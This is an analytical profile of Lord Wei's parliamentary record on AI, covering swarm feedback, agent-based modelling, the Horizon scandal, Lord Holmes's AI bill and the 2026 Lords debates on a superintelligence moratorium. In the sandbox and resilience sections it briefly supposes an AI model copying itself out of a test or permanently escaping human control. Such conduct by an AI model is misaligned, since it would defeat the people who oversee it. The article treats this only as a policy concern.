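# Nat Wei (Lord Wei) on AI regulation and superintelligence in the House of Lords

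## Who Nat Wei is and what a member of the House of Lords can do about AI

Nat Wei (Lord Wei) is a British social entrepreneur and technology adviser who has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, since 2010. He is a Conservative life peer, so he keeps his seat for life and his heirs do not inherit the title. His remarks on AI in Parliament come chiefly from a December 2021 speech that recommended AI-assisted tools for making policy. He has given no known speech there on the safety of advanced AI or on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

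### Schools, charities and the Big Society

Wei spent most of his early career starting organisations that work with schools and young people. He began at the management consultancy McKinsey & Company, where he specialised in technology, according to Lord Wei's *About*. UK Parliament's *Lord Wei* page dates that job to 1999–2002 and lists him as a director of Teach First from 2002 to 2005. Teach First is a charity that recruits graduates and trains them on the job as teachers in schools serving poorer areas. Brett Wigdortz, whom Wei knew from McKinsey, founded it in 2002. Wei was part of the founding team, though his own website calls him a co-founder.

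After a short time at Bridges Ventures, a social investment fund, he joined the children's charity Absolute Return for Kids (ARK). There he helped set up Future Leaders, a programme that identified teachers with the potential to become heads, trained them and placed them in urban schools. He ran it in 2006 and 2007.

The Shaftesbury Partnership, which Wei founded in 2005, takes Victorian social reformers as its model and tries to design social programmes that can grow to a large scale. One result was The Challenge Network, a charity Wei co-founded, which ran a two-month civic service programme. The programme tested the idea of a National Citizen Service for teenagers and drew interest from both the Labour government and the Conservative opposition. Another result was NurseFirst, a 2011 pilot that taught clinicians to develop and cost their own innovations. A report two years later credited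 the first group with business plans for £1.2 million of savings over three years. Those were plans, so they are weak evidence of what the health service actually saved.

This work fitted closely with the Big Society, David Cameron's programme to shift some of the work of the state to charities, volunteers and communities. Cameron launched it as government policy on 18 May 2010, a week after becoming prime minister. At the same event, he named Wei as the government's adviser on the programme and announced that Wei would become a peer. The adviser post was unpaid. Wei worked one day a week from the Office for Civil Society, part of the Cabinet Office, and advised on how departments should carry out the programme. The *Lord Wei* page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, dates his membership of the Lords from 28 May 2010. He was 33 and remained the youngest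 member of the House until 2016.

The advisory post lasted a year. On 24 May 2011 Wei announced that he was leaving it to work on Big Society ideas as a volunteer. He had earlier said that the demands of the job had caused him financial difficulties. Cameron credited him with a part in the National Citizen Service, a programme of community organisers, and the Big Society Bank, which was to finance charities and social enterprises. UK Parliament lists no government post for him since. Any influence Wei has on AI policy therefore comes from his seat in the Lords and his work outside it.

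### Technology, investment and declared interests

That outside work moved towards technology over the following decade. The extent of the change is visible in the Register of Lords' Interests, where peers must list their jobs, shareholdings and other relevant connections. In November 2014 Wei's entry was mostly about education, property and trade with China. It listed a directorship of the Manchester China Forum, one small technology venture, and his own advisory company, Shoreditch Ventures, whose clients were a schools business, a foundation and Manchester Airport Group.

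A later copy of the register, House of Lords (2023), has entries for Wei that run to October 2021, and by then the balance was quite different. These are the interests closest to technology and investment:

| Organisation | What it does | Wei's declared role |
|---|---|---|
| Shoreditch Ventures | Advises boards on technology, impact and investment strategy | Director and controlling owner |
| Sweetbridge | Financial technology for supply chain risk | Director |
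| Fortunis Capital | Backs science and engineering innovation in the UK | Non-executive director |
| Future Planet Capital | Sustainable investment | Member of advisory board |
| Dot Investing | Asset management using technology | Adviser |
| Mployble | Education technology | Director and shareholder |
| Meris Education | Education technology | Chairman and shareholder |
| Crayfish.IO | Online platform for freelancers | Shareholder |
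| Shaftesbury Partnership | Social business and think tank | Director |

Wei also declared a talk on digital transformation to senior managers at the events and publishing company Informa.

None of the descriptions in the 2021 entry mentions AI. The omission means little, because the entry is five years old and a peer who advises an investment firm registers the firm, not every company in which it holds a stake. Those stakes become known only when the peer mentions them. In a July 2021 debate, for example, Wei told the House that Future Planet Capital had a stake in Vaccitech, the start-up behind the original research for the AstraZeneca vaccine (republished by Parallel Parliament as *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) (Amendment) (Coronavirus) Regulations 2021*, 2021). He declared his role at the same firm again in January 2025, before a speech on energy storage.

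One of Wei's declarations of interest bears directly on AI. At the start of a December 2021 speech on how the Lords governs itself, he declared an interest as a partner of the Shaftesbury Partnership, which was exploring some of the tools he went on to recommend. *Speeches*, the list on his own website, reproduces this opening. He followed the rules by declaring the interest, and it doesn't make his proposals wrong, but a reader should weigh the speech with it in mind.

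### The Science and Technology Committee

Wei is no longer a member of the Lords Science and Technology Committee, although some biographies, including the one on his own website, describe him as a current member. Parallel Parliament gives his term as 12 May 2022 to 30 January 2025, so he had no part in anything the committee has concluded about AI since then. Parliament's own documents fit those dates. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) lists him as present at a hearing on 16 April 2024, and Wei (2025), in *Long-duration Energy Storage (Science and Technology Committee Report)*, told the House that serving on the committee had been an honour.

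His one earlier committee post was on the EU Internal Market Sub-Committee, from 23 June 2015 to 5 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Wei* committee record. (His website names the Internal Affairs committee instead, which seems to be a slip.)

### What a peer can do

The easiest step for a peer who wanted Britain to put a legal limit on the development of superintelligence would be to say so in the chamber, where Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament, would record it. Peers often speak at a bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles. Wei spoke at one in July 2020, on the Business and Planning Bill, and Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* extracts show him supporting its measures. A peer can also raise a subject without a bill through a question for short debate, a Lords debate of limited length that opens with a question to the government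 and ends without a vote. A minister would have to state the government's position on superintelligence, which would be useful because that position may be vague.

Written questions do the same on a smaller scale. In October 2025 Wei asked when the Department for Education would publish its assessment of the data protection risks in planned registers of children who are not in school. The department replied that it intended to publish before the registers came into use. The answer has no legal force, but Wei can quote it to ministers if the department fails to do so. Peers must declare any registered interest that is relevant to a written question, and they did so for 97 questions in 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

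Amendments come closer to changing the law, and they are the tool Wei has used most in recent years. Westminster Brief's *Lord Wei*, an archive page drawn from Hansard, lists six debates between May 2025 and January 2026, all on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. In one of them, on 3 July 2025, he spoke twelve times. His amendments mostly sought to protect families who educate their children at home. Peers propose some amendments in a serious attempt to rewrite a clause and others to make a minister explain it. Wei said one of his own, on the government's use of data, was mainly there "to probe the Government's intention". An amendment has to be relevant to its bill, so a peer worried about superintelligence cannot attach a limit on AI development to a bill about schools and must wait for the government to introduce a suitable bill.

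A member of either House who is not a minister can also introduce a bill, known as a private member's bill, but few of these become law. The usual obstacle for those that start in the Lords is a lack of time in the House of Commons, where the government controls most of the timetable. Wei has never introduced a bill of his own.

Committee work is slower and more collective. The Science and Technology Committee works mainly through inquiries, in which it takes evidence, publishes a report and expects a reply from the government. *Don't fail to scale*, its January 2025 report on engineering biology, came out while Wei was still a member. It recommended, among dozens of other things, that the government make AI and computing infrastructure accessible for machine learning in fields such as engineering biology. The committee worded its recommendations as things that "should" or "must" happen,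 but it had no power to make the government act on them. When peers debated the report that April, the motion only asked them to take note of it (Parallel Parliament, 2025), which committed nobody to anything. A committee report is also not good evidence of what any one member thinks. Wei is named in this one along with every other member, and the committee made the recommendation on AI infrastructure collectively.

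Finally, a peer can vote, and Wei still does so regularly. UK Parliament's *Voting record* includes his vote on the Armed Forces Bill on 20 October 2026, which his side won by 243 to 168. In the 80 votes Parallel Parliament counted since the 2024 election, he had never gone against the majority of Conservative peers. If the Lords voted on limiting AI development, his vote would probably be better evidence of the party's line than of his own opinion.

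### Why none of this binds the government

A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text. If the Lords add a limit on superintelligence to a government bill, the Commons can remove it, and a government with a majority there will usually get its way. The Lords can send the amendment back, but by convention the unelected House gives way in the end. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 also allow the Commons to enact most bills without the Lords' consent after roughly a year. The Lords have no equivalent power, so they cannot impose a law that the Commons doesn't want. They can veto most secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts, but they hardly ever do, and each peer has only one vote among hundreds.

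In a debate on reducing the size of the House of Lords, summarised in Lord Wei's *Long reads etc*, Wei similarly called it a revising chamber that suggests improvements to laws, under conventions that give the Commons primacy. He compared it to a human Wikipedia for the country's legislation.

A peer can still persuade and delay, and Wei's work on home education shows roughly what that can achieve. In 2022 he tabled amendments to the Schools Bill, including one for an ombudsman to protect home educators. The Conservative government abandoned the bill that December, after heavy criticism in the Lords that was mostly about other parts of it. The Labour government then revived the proposal for a register of children not in school in its own bill, and Wei made many of the same arguments again. In January 2026 he opened a speech on the register by acknowledging points on which ministers had listened.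 This took years of detailed work on a single subject, from an office that in 2021 had a volunteer head of research one day a week and an intern four days a week. A peer can also lend their name to an outside campaign, such as that of ControlAI, a non-profit that seeks binding limits on superintelligence. That takes far less effort but has no procedural effect in Parliament.

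## What Wei has said about AI, work and society

Wei has said very little about AI in the House of Lords. He appears to have named it in only one speech there, in June 2023, when he listed it among the industries Britain should back. He gave his fullest view of it in a January 2024 article on his own website, written after the Post Office scandal. He has also promoted several tools that use crowds or simulations to improve policy. Only some of these are AI, though people tend to describe them all that way.

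### Testing laws on the public

Wei (2021) recommended "technology such as swarm-based feedback" in his speech of 8 December 2021, *House of Lords governance*. He didn't mention AI or explain how the technology works, so online biographies overstate the speech when they cite it as support for "AI-assisted" swarm tools.

In the debate, Wei argued that the House exists to make better laws and should judge itself by whether anyone uses them. He said that many recent laws, especially those ministers had pushed through with delegated powers, were barely used, if at all, in the courts or in practice. He proposed a single measure, which was Parliament's spending on lawmaking divided by the number of laws in use, as a rolling average over ten years. He guessed that the result would be several million pounds per law but said he hadn't done the calculation.

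His remedies would apply both before and after a law passes. Peers, and one day the public, would suggest changes to drafts on a wiki and predict what would work. Judges and experts would look for ways a proposal could fail. Six months or a year after a law passed, swarm feedback would be used to check whether it was serving its purpose, and people could rate it much as they rate hotels on Tripadvisor.

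Wei didn't name a product. The best-known swarm tool, from the American company Unanimous AI, works roughly like this when the question is about a law:

1. An organiser gathers a group online, perhaps fifty people whom the law affects, and asks them all at once how well it is working. Several possible answers appear on the screen.
2. Each person pulls a shared marker towards the answer they prefer.
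3. Everyone watches the marker move and can react. Some hold firm, and others switch to a second choice when their favourite is losing.
4. Software tracks this behaviour and estimates how strongly each person holds their view. This is the part that people call AI.
5. The marker settles on an answer, often within a minute or so, or it fails to settle because the group is split.

An ordinary poll counts firm and casual opinions equally and gives people no chance to find a compromise. A swarm does better on both. But pooled judgements are most accurate when people's mistakes are independent and cancel out, and in a swarm everyone can see which way the group is leaning. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge. A driver who has just paid a fine will have strong views on a speed limit but probably won't know whether it has reduced deaths. Swarm feedback could be a cheap way to find out where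 a law is causing trouble, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether the law has worked.

A more basic problem with Wei's cost measure is that a law can succeed without anyone using it in court. If everybody obeys a ban, there are no court cases to count, so the ban would look like a waste of money. He did say that laws should also be "deployed for the benefit of the public", which is a better test but much harder to measure. Six months is also early to judge a law, since parts of many Acts haven't come into force by then.

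The response to Wei was friendly and vague. In Parallel Parliament's *All 17 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 8th Dec 2021* (2021), the Green peer Baroness Bennett, who spoke next, agreed that the public should be more involved. No minister answered him. The only minister who speaks in the extracts on Parallel Parliament is the Leader of the House, who explained that she had missed the start because of a Cabinet meeting. Lord Gardiner, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied on behalf of the House, not the government. He didn't mention swarms and said he was "not very technical", but he agreed that Parliament should road-test laws and welcomed a proposal for a committee to review Acts after they pass.

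### Simulating inequality

Wei has also promoted agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individual people or firms, called agents. Each agent repeatedly follows a few simple rules, and the modeller studies the pattern that emerges. The method does not require AI. In *Decoding Pareto*, Wei (2024) recommended it for studying inequality and credited the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud with making such models possible.

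In the models Wei describes, everyone starts with equal wealth and earns random returns on it. The following example uses invented numbers, not Wei's or Bouchaud's. Four people start with £100 each. A person's wealth grows by 50% in a good year and falls by 30% in a bad year. Each person has a different sequence of good and bad years over two years. The last column shows the same two years if everyone also pays 20% of their wealth into a pool at the end of each year and the pool is shared equally.

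| Person | Luck | Wealth with no pool | Wealth with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Good, good | £225 | £195 |
| Bob | Good, bad | £105 | £104 |
| Cat | Bad, good | £105 | £118 |
| Dev | Bad, bad | £49 | £68 |

Without the pool, Ann's share of the total rises from 25% to 46% in two years, though nobody here is cleverer or greedier than anyone else. A real model would have thousands of agents and many more rounds, and the modeller would run it repeatedly to see which results depend on chance.

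Wei concluded from models like this that neither left-wing nor right-wing economics addresses the causes of inequality, because faster growth can make inequality worse and redistribution leaves its causes in place. He preferred to help people build wider networks, through schemes such as Teach First (which he helped to start) and angel investing, in which wealthy individuals put money into young companies. The example gives some reason to doubt him about redistribution. The pool cuts Ann's share to 40%, and if it continued every year it would stop wealth from concentrating without limit. The pool leaves the luck in place, as Wei would point out, but it reduces inequality in this example, which is mostly what a government wants to know about a policy.

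He also overstated how new the idea was when he wrote that before this work nobody really understood mathematically how inequality arises. By the 1950s, economists already had models in which random growth produced very unequal fortunes. The economist Alberto Bisin told the Stone Center (2025) that his research on wealth began from a regularity associated with Vilfredo Pareto, who worked at the start of the twentieth century.

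A harder problem with governing by these models is that the modeller's choice of rules can determine the result in advance. In the version in Third Bit's *Wealth Inequality in an Exchange Economy*, two agents meet at random and the poorer one always gives a random fraction of their wealth to the richer. If the poorer has 0.4 units, the richer has 1.6 and the fraction is a quarter, they leave with 0.3 and 1.7. That rule makes it almost inevitable that a few agents end up with most of the wealth. A minister who relied on such a model would need to publish its rules and show that the conclusion still holds when they are reasonably changed. Otherwise, whoever wrote the rules would be making policy without Parliament being able to question them about it.

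Durlauf, McMillon and Page (2025) make a more careful case for this kind of work. They think complexity theory, the broader field that includes agent-based models, can add to traditional economics, particularly by distinguishing between inequality that emerges from the bottom up and inequality that institutions impose. Wei himself conceded that the models won't always give an exact answer, but said they help people compare scenarios and prepare for crises. He announced that a consortium called 4Impact was being set up to offer policymakers such models, along with predictive tools and better ways to measure social impact.

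Measurement is also the main link between technology and his two "Wei Forward" reports, which are about how to persuade insurers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to put more money into venture capital that aims at social benefit. Biographies cite the second report for his support for technology-aided impact measurement, which uses data to estimate how much good an investment has done. The biographies don't connect either report with a position on AI.

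### When the computer is wrong

Over more than a decade, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because Horizon, a faulty accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing from their accounts. In *The Fujitsu Scandal*, Wei (2024) called the affair a precursor to what people will face as AI "begins to take over every system citizens have to deal with".

Wei said this happened because officials trusted a digital copy of reality over the people it described. Unless someone checks the copy against the world, errors creep in, and across a whole country even a low error rate does great harm. In a population of ten million, a system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand accuses 10,000 innocent people. Wei said the next people harmed could include bank customers, people linked to crimes by mistake, and parents whom a system accuses of neglect.

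He wanted software to follow the principles of the common law, the law English judges have built up through their decisions. It should treat users as innocent until proven guilty, let them appeal and give them a person to argue their side. He also called for forensic investigators who could challenge the data for people unable to do so themselves. He wanted government to give small suppliers time to pilot replacements for failing systems. A former senior civil servant had told him that he gave up meeting start-ups because so few got through procurement. Wei also suggested prediction markets for government projects, in which people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, say £1 if a new computer system opens on time. A price of 30p would mean that traders put the chance at about 30%, and a minister who went ahead anyway would have to explain why.

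The right of appeal is the best of these ideas, because it would help whatever kind of system had made the mistake. But Wei didn't say who is responsible when an official follows a model's wrong advice. The official can blame the software, the supplier can blame the data, and the department can blame the supplier. Wei even warned against too much attention to individual politicians and executives, since the system had failed "at every level". He may be right, but a postmaster who wants compensation needs somebody to claim it from. Prediction markets don't provide that, because traders who get it wrong lose their stake but don't have to compensate the victims.

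The common law is also a less reliable guide than he suggested. Under the common law, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and this presumption made it harder for the postmasters to defend themselves.

### Jobs and growth

Wei's main comments on automation and work date from 15 November 2014, according to the index *Posts Tagged ‘business’* on his website. They discuss driverless cars and "new technologies" in general, but do not mention AI by name. In *Technological progress has meant jobs have been adjusting*, Wei (2014) accepted that every industrial revolution had created new kinds of work, but worried that this one might move too fast and that the new jobs might not go to the people who had lost the old ones. He wrote that technology companies employ few people, and that those they do employ are not taxi drivers or waiters.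 He feared a very unequal society in which technocrats own the capital, which might lead to unrest.

He relied on a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which he took to mean that 47% of occupational categories were at high risk. Their figure was a share of American employment, not of occupational categories. It covered jobs that machines might be able to do, and did not predict how many would disappear. Wei himself forecast that taxi drivers could be rare in many places within 20 years, by 2034.

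He proposed that technology companies create new businesses and occupations for the workers they displace, and said he was working with others on business models of that kind. Most companies seem to have little reason to do this. A firm that replaces its drivers to save money gains nothing by spending the savings on jobs for them, and a rival that doesn't create such jobs can charge less. Wei proposed no tax, subsidy or legal duty that would give companies a reason to do it.

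By 2023 he was talking about AI mainly as an economic opportunity. He spoke in a Lords debate on whether Britain could become a "science and technology superpower", which Parallel Parliament (2023) dates to 7 June. In *Science and Technology Superpower*, Wei (2023) argued that Britain has a small home market and limited capital, so it must "pick our battles". His long list began with AI and machine learning and also included space and satellites, financial technology, energy, and medicine and the life sciences. Baroness Brown of Cambridge, who opened the debate, had already asked whether Britain was spreading itself too thinly, and compared its £1 billion for semiconductors with $52 billion in the United States. Wei asked the minister how to build on the success of the Vaccine Taskforce, and said nothing about what AI might do to jobs.

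In the January 2025 debate on energy storage, Wei suggested that data centres and other large users of electricity should pilot new ways to store and generate it, because they have money and predictable needs. He didn't mention AI, though many data centres run it.

### Debates since 2024

For the Parliament elected in 2024, UK Parliament data list 19 contributions by Wei on Department for Education business, nine on Work and Pensions and one on the Treasury. The Work and Pensions entries do not necessarily show his views on AI and jobs, since the one for 10 September 2025 is on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill (Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2025) files it under Work and Pensions). The minister who most often answers him on schools holds a post in the Department for Work and Pensions.

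Two of his amendments to that bill are meant to give families some protection from officials who may have got things wrong, a concern they share with the Post Office article. One, in Parallel Parliament's *7 Lord Wei debates involving the Department for Education*, would make a council give public reasons whenever it overrode a board of home-educating parents. Another, in the same list, would remove its power to ask to visit a child at home. But the amendments are about the powers of councils and can hardly be counted as AI policy. On his website, the Post Office article is the only recent entry in *Posts by Lord Wei of Shoreditch* with AI in its title.

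Wei did not speak in the long Lords debate on AI and human relationships that the Archbishop of Canterbury led on 5 June 2026, although it covered both of the subjects he had written about. (Lord Weir of Ballyholme, who appears in that day's record, is a different person.) According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Craig of Radley asked who is accountable when a decision supported by AI goes wrong, and other peers brought up the Horizon scandal. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, pointed to its standards for the use of AI in public services. On jobs, she said that AI may be changing hiring in some occupations but that no single factor explains the trend, and that a new AI and Future of Work Unit would monitor it. Wei's absence is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because it was a Friday sitting and peers miss plenty of debates on subjects they care about.

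## Where Wei stands in the record on AI regulation and superintelligence

Wei has taken no known position on superintelligence. He did not speak on Lord Holmes's bill to regulate AI or in the Lords debates on superintelligence in early 2026, and no evidence links him to ControlAI's campaign. That doesn't mean he opposes limits on advanced AI, since most peers have not spoken about the subject either. A few of his remarks on other subjects hint at how he might approach this one.

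### Agile rules and tough enforcement

Wei came closest to stating a view on regulating AI in his June 2023 speech, in which he named AI among the industries Britain should back. He asked for "an agile approach to regulation and policy-making" and for regulators who understand science and technology. He also wanted more regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. For example, a bank could let an AI system decide 500 loan applications, and the regulator could look for unfair refusals before the bank used the system on everyone.

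Wei saw this as a way for a small country to get ahead of larger ones. It suits products whose mistakes are small and easy to fix, such as a wrongly refused loan. It would be much less useful for a model that might copy itself out of the test or help someone make a weapon, because the harm could spread before anyone stopped the trial. Wei was talking about new technology in general and didn't discuss such models.

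Wei isn't against strict regulation as such. In a May 2018 debate on competition policy after Brexit, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *5 Lord Wei debates involving the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial*, he said that capitalism needs "rigorous enforcement of anti-trust measures". He complained that European investigations of technology companies often began years after the disputed events, and that the fines were not always large enough to hurt. He also said that some large firms bought start-up competitors and shut them down, in deals too small to attract the authorities' attention. He wanted the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law in Britain, to have more money and a very visible lead prosecutor. In the same speech he asked for less paperwork on state aid.

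Someone with those views could easily want light rules for AI start-ups and tough action against the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Wei has never said that he does. Competition policy could even make AI less safe, since more competitors may mean a faster race.

His written questions add little. Parallel Parliament lists nine between April 2017 and March 2026, none of them on AI safety. One, from April 2017, asked what the government was doing about new types of work, new businesses and workplace training as automation affected jobs. Parliament was about to close for an election, and the minister replied that there was no time to answer. The two most recent, from March 2026, are questions he might well also ask about an AI bill. One asked why the schools bill had gone ahead before the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises official estimates of what new rules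 will cost, had finished its work. The other asked whether anything ensures that Parliament is told when this happens.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, brought the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill. At its second reading on 22 March 2024, he took the House through it clause by clause, according to Hansard. These were the main proposals:

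- An AI authority would examine whether existing regulators could cope with AI and point out any gaps between them.
- Principles from a government policy paper, such as transparency and fairness, would become law.
- Firms would be able to test AI products in sandboxes.
- Organisations using AI would need a responsible officer to see that they used it safely and without bias. In a small firm this could be part of somebody's job.
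- Suppliers would have to label products and services that involved AI, and report any use of other people's data or intellectual property to the authority.
- The public would have a say in how AI developed.
- Ministers would be able to create offences and fines through regulations.

Holmes gave the example of a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly leaves off a shortlist, and who has no obvious regulator to turn to. The authority would be responsible for spotting that gap. He didn't describe it as a body that would hear the applicant's complaint. He assured peers that it would not be "huge" or "cumbersome".

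The bill addressed harms that were already happening, such as unfair decisions and the use of artists' work without payment. None of the clauses he described would limit how capable an AI system could become. A peer's position on the bill therefore does not show whether they would support a moratorium on superintelligence.

Wei had reasons to be interested in the bill. He had asked for more sandboxes nine months earlier, in a debate where Holmes also praised them (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Holmes thought public engagement was probably the most important part of the bill, and Wei had proposed in 2021 that Parliament test its laws on the public. But Wei is not on UK Parliament's list of 21 speakers for the second reading, which includes nine Conservatives.

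Speakers' lists can change at short notice, so it is useful to check Wei's own record too. Parallel Parliament lists nothing by him between a speech on pupils' mental health on 22 February 2024 and the energy storage debate on 9 January 2025, so he seems not to have spoken at any stage of the bill in the Lords.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued for the bill. He said that innovators dread regulation because Parliament has made it complicated, and that a few simple principles applied to every market would be better. He added that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes gone wrong by making separate rules for separate markets. The opposing view is that AI has too many uses for a single law. Lord Leong, speaking for the Labour government in January 2026, thought it would be "very difficult" for one AI bill to cover everything. That is a good objection to a law with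 detailed rules for every use, but a weaker one to Holmes's bill, which would have kept the existing regulators and added a body to find what they missed.

The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024 and sent it to the Commons, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. Parliament closed for a general election two weeks later, and the bill lapsed with most other unfinished business. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. The new version doesn't appear to have reached a second reading, so there was probably no debate on it for Wei to join.

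Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2026, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that 18 months had passed without a consultation or a draft bill.

### The superintelligence debates of 2026

Peers raised advanced AI at least five times in under four weeks at the start of 2026, and Wei did not speak on any of these occasions.

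| Date | Who opened | What they asked the government |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Fairfax of Cameron (Conservative) | How it would keep advanced AI safe and controllable |
| 22 January | Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town (Labour) | How it was preparing for AI's risks and opportunities |
| 26 January | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (Labour) | How it planned to regulate the development of superintelligence |
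| 29 January | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (Labour) | Whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence |
| 3 February | Baroness Berger (Labour) | When it expected superintelligence, and with what effect on Britain |

The debate on 29 January was the most direct test of opinion. It was a question for short debate with about four minutes for each speech, so nobody could argue a case at length. The transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2026) has speeches from ten peers and a minister.

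Hunt argued that AI companies are racing because each fears its competitors, which makes it hard for any of them to stop alone. He wanted governments to agree a halt that applied to everyone. He answered peers who thought this unrealistic by citing the arms control treaties of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has ratified. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, but the treaty still did a great deal of good because most countries kept to it. A moratorium on superintelligence would need much better compliance, because one country or company that broke the rules might be enough to cause disaster.

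Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but not possible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. She proposed steps Britain could take alone. Companies would have to report how they use AI and submit to audits, and researchers would have to tell the government what they were working on.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), objected instead that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had reached this conclusion after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and at the Alan Turing Institute. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI. The consultation would consider whether the law should require companies to open their models for safety testing,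 which they currently do by voluntary agreement.

Unlike Tarassenko, the Conservative Lord Markham said why enforcement would fail. He said that building superintelligence takes far fewer resources than building nuclear weapons and is much easier to hide, so a halt by the West alone could hand victory to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so this danger applies to his proposal only if other countries refused to join or cheated.

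Markham may also have been too pessimistic about detection. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, another Conservative, had described the supply chain. The most advanced systems need chips that only a small number of machines can make, and companies install those chips in enormous data centres. Governments could monitor both. A ban on the largest training runs therefore looks enforceable for now, though it would become harder to enforce as chips spread and developers learned to do more with less computing power.

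Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, neither accepted nor expressly rejected a moratorium. She said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Under this approach, the medicines regulator oversees AI that reads scans, and the financial regulator oversees AI that approves loans. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control. She would not speculate about legislation.

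The weakness of the government's approach is that a laboratory can train a very dangerous model before anyone uses it. Clement-Jones made this point on 8 January, when he asked Lord Leong whether the policy gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, from data centres to finished products, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. In Parallel Parliament's transcript of Hunt's question on 26 January, Lloyd takes much the same position and adds that people still disagree about whether superintelligence is achievable.

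Ministers gave no timetable either. When Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, asked for one on 22 January, Leong described the existing policy instead (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Later in the year, in response to a question on global governance, the government was still promising to work with other countries (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Clement-Jones was still asking when the government would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years before.

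Wei spoke five times on the schools bill on 28 January, the day before the moratorium debate, according to Parallel Parliament. He is a parent of home-educated children and had many amendments to defend, so his focus on that bill is not surprising, but it suggests that superintelligence was not among his priorities.

An archive of UK Parliament transcripts, as it stood in mid-July 2026, has no speech by Wei on any subject after 28 January. The archive sometimes omits speakers' names, so this is weaker evidence than the transcripts for January and February, which name everyone who spoke. It also does not cover anything he has said since mid-July.

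Wei's party affiliation doesn't indicate what he would have said, because its peers held different views. In the debate on 8 January, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax called superintelligence an extinction threat and asked the government to prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Goldsmith wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone knew how to control it. Lord Colgrain was mainly worried that uncertainty about future rules would damage business confidence.

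Lord Ranger of Northwood, who co-founded an alliance of small AI firms, favoured "a proportionate approach" on 3 February. He said most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all, although the minister had just told the House that some expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Wei's enthusiasm for start-ups and agile rules seems closest to Ranger's position, but someone with that outlook can still treat superintelligence as an exception.

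Wei also did not speak in an earlier debate on advanced AI, on 24 July 2023. His list of speeches has nothing between 7 June 2023 and February 2024. The crossbencher Lord Ravensdale, in his opening speech, compared the possible arrival of superintelligence to Cortés's ships appearing off the Aztec coast (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2023).

### Preparing for disasters

Wei came closest to discussing catastrophic risk on 22 April 2021, in a debate on the government's review of defence and foreign policy (full speech in Parallel Parliament, *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy*, 2021). He warned of more shocks to come, including a major hack, a drone attack on a city and another pandemic, natural or man-made. He said Covid-19 had shown that an enemy could shut down much of the economy without an army, by filling the hospitals with patients.

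Wei's answer was to make the country more resilient by protecting the internet against attacks by future quantum computers and moving more diagnosis and treatment out of large hospitals, which he saw as easy targets. He also wanted medical trials to run permanently so that the country could develop vaccines and drugs faster in the next emergency. He asked what guidance the government would give people on coping if the internet and power supplies went down.

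Wei did not mention AI. He referred to enemies "human or non-human in nature", but "non-human" most likely meant viruses rather than machines, because he was talking about hospitals and had just discussed Covid-19.

Some of Wei's proposals would help against the misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but they would do much less against the danger that Fairfax and Hunt described. Resilience depends on a society being able to recover from a disaster and do better next time. If a superintelligent system permanently escaped human control, there might be no recovery, and preparation would have to take the form of prevention. Wei's speech shows that he takes unlikely disasters seriously and expects the government to plan for them, but not whether he would accept this distinction between disasters that allow recovery and those that don't.

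### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI's campaign statement for British parliamentarians says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The organisation's wider proposals go further. As Clement-Jones summarised them on 29 January, they would:

- ban the deliberate development of superintelligence;
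- prohibit certain dangerous capabilities;
- make developers demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it;
- require licences for advanced AI.

A parliamentarian who supports the statement has therefore asked for binding rules, but hasn't necessarily endorsed a ban or every other item on that list.

Clement-Jones said there were more than 100 supporters from several parties, and by July 2026 there were more than 125. Even if all of them sat at Westminster, they would make up only about one in ten members of the two Houses, so a peer who hasn't signed is in the large majority.

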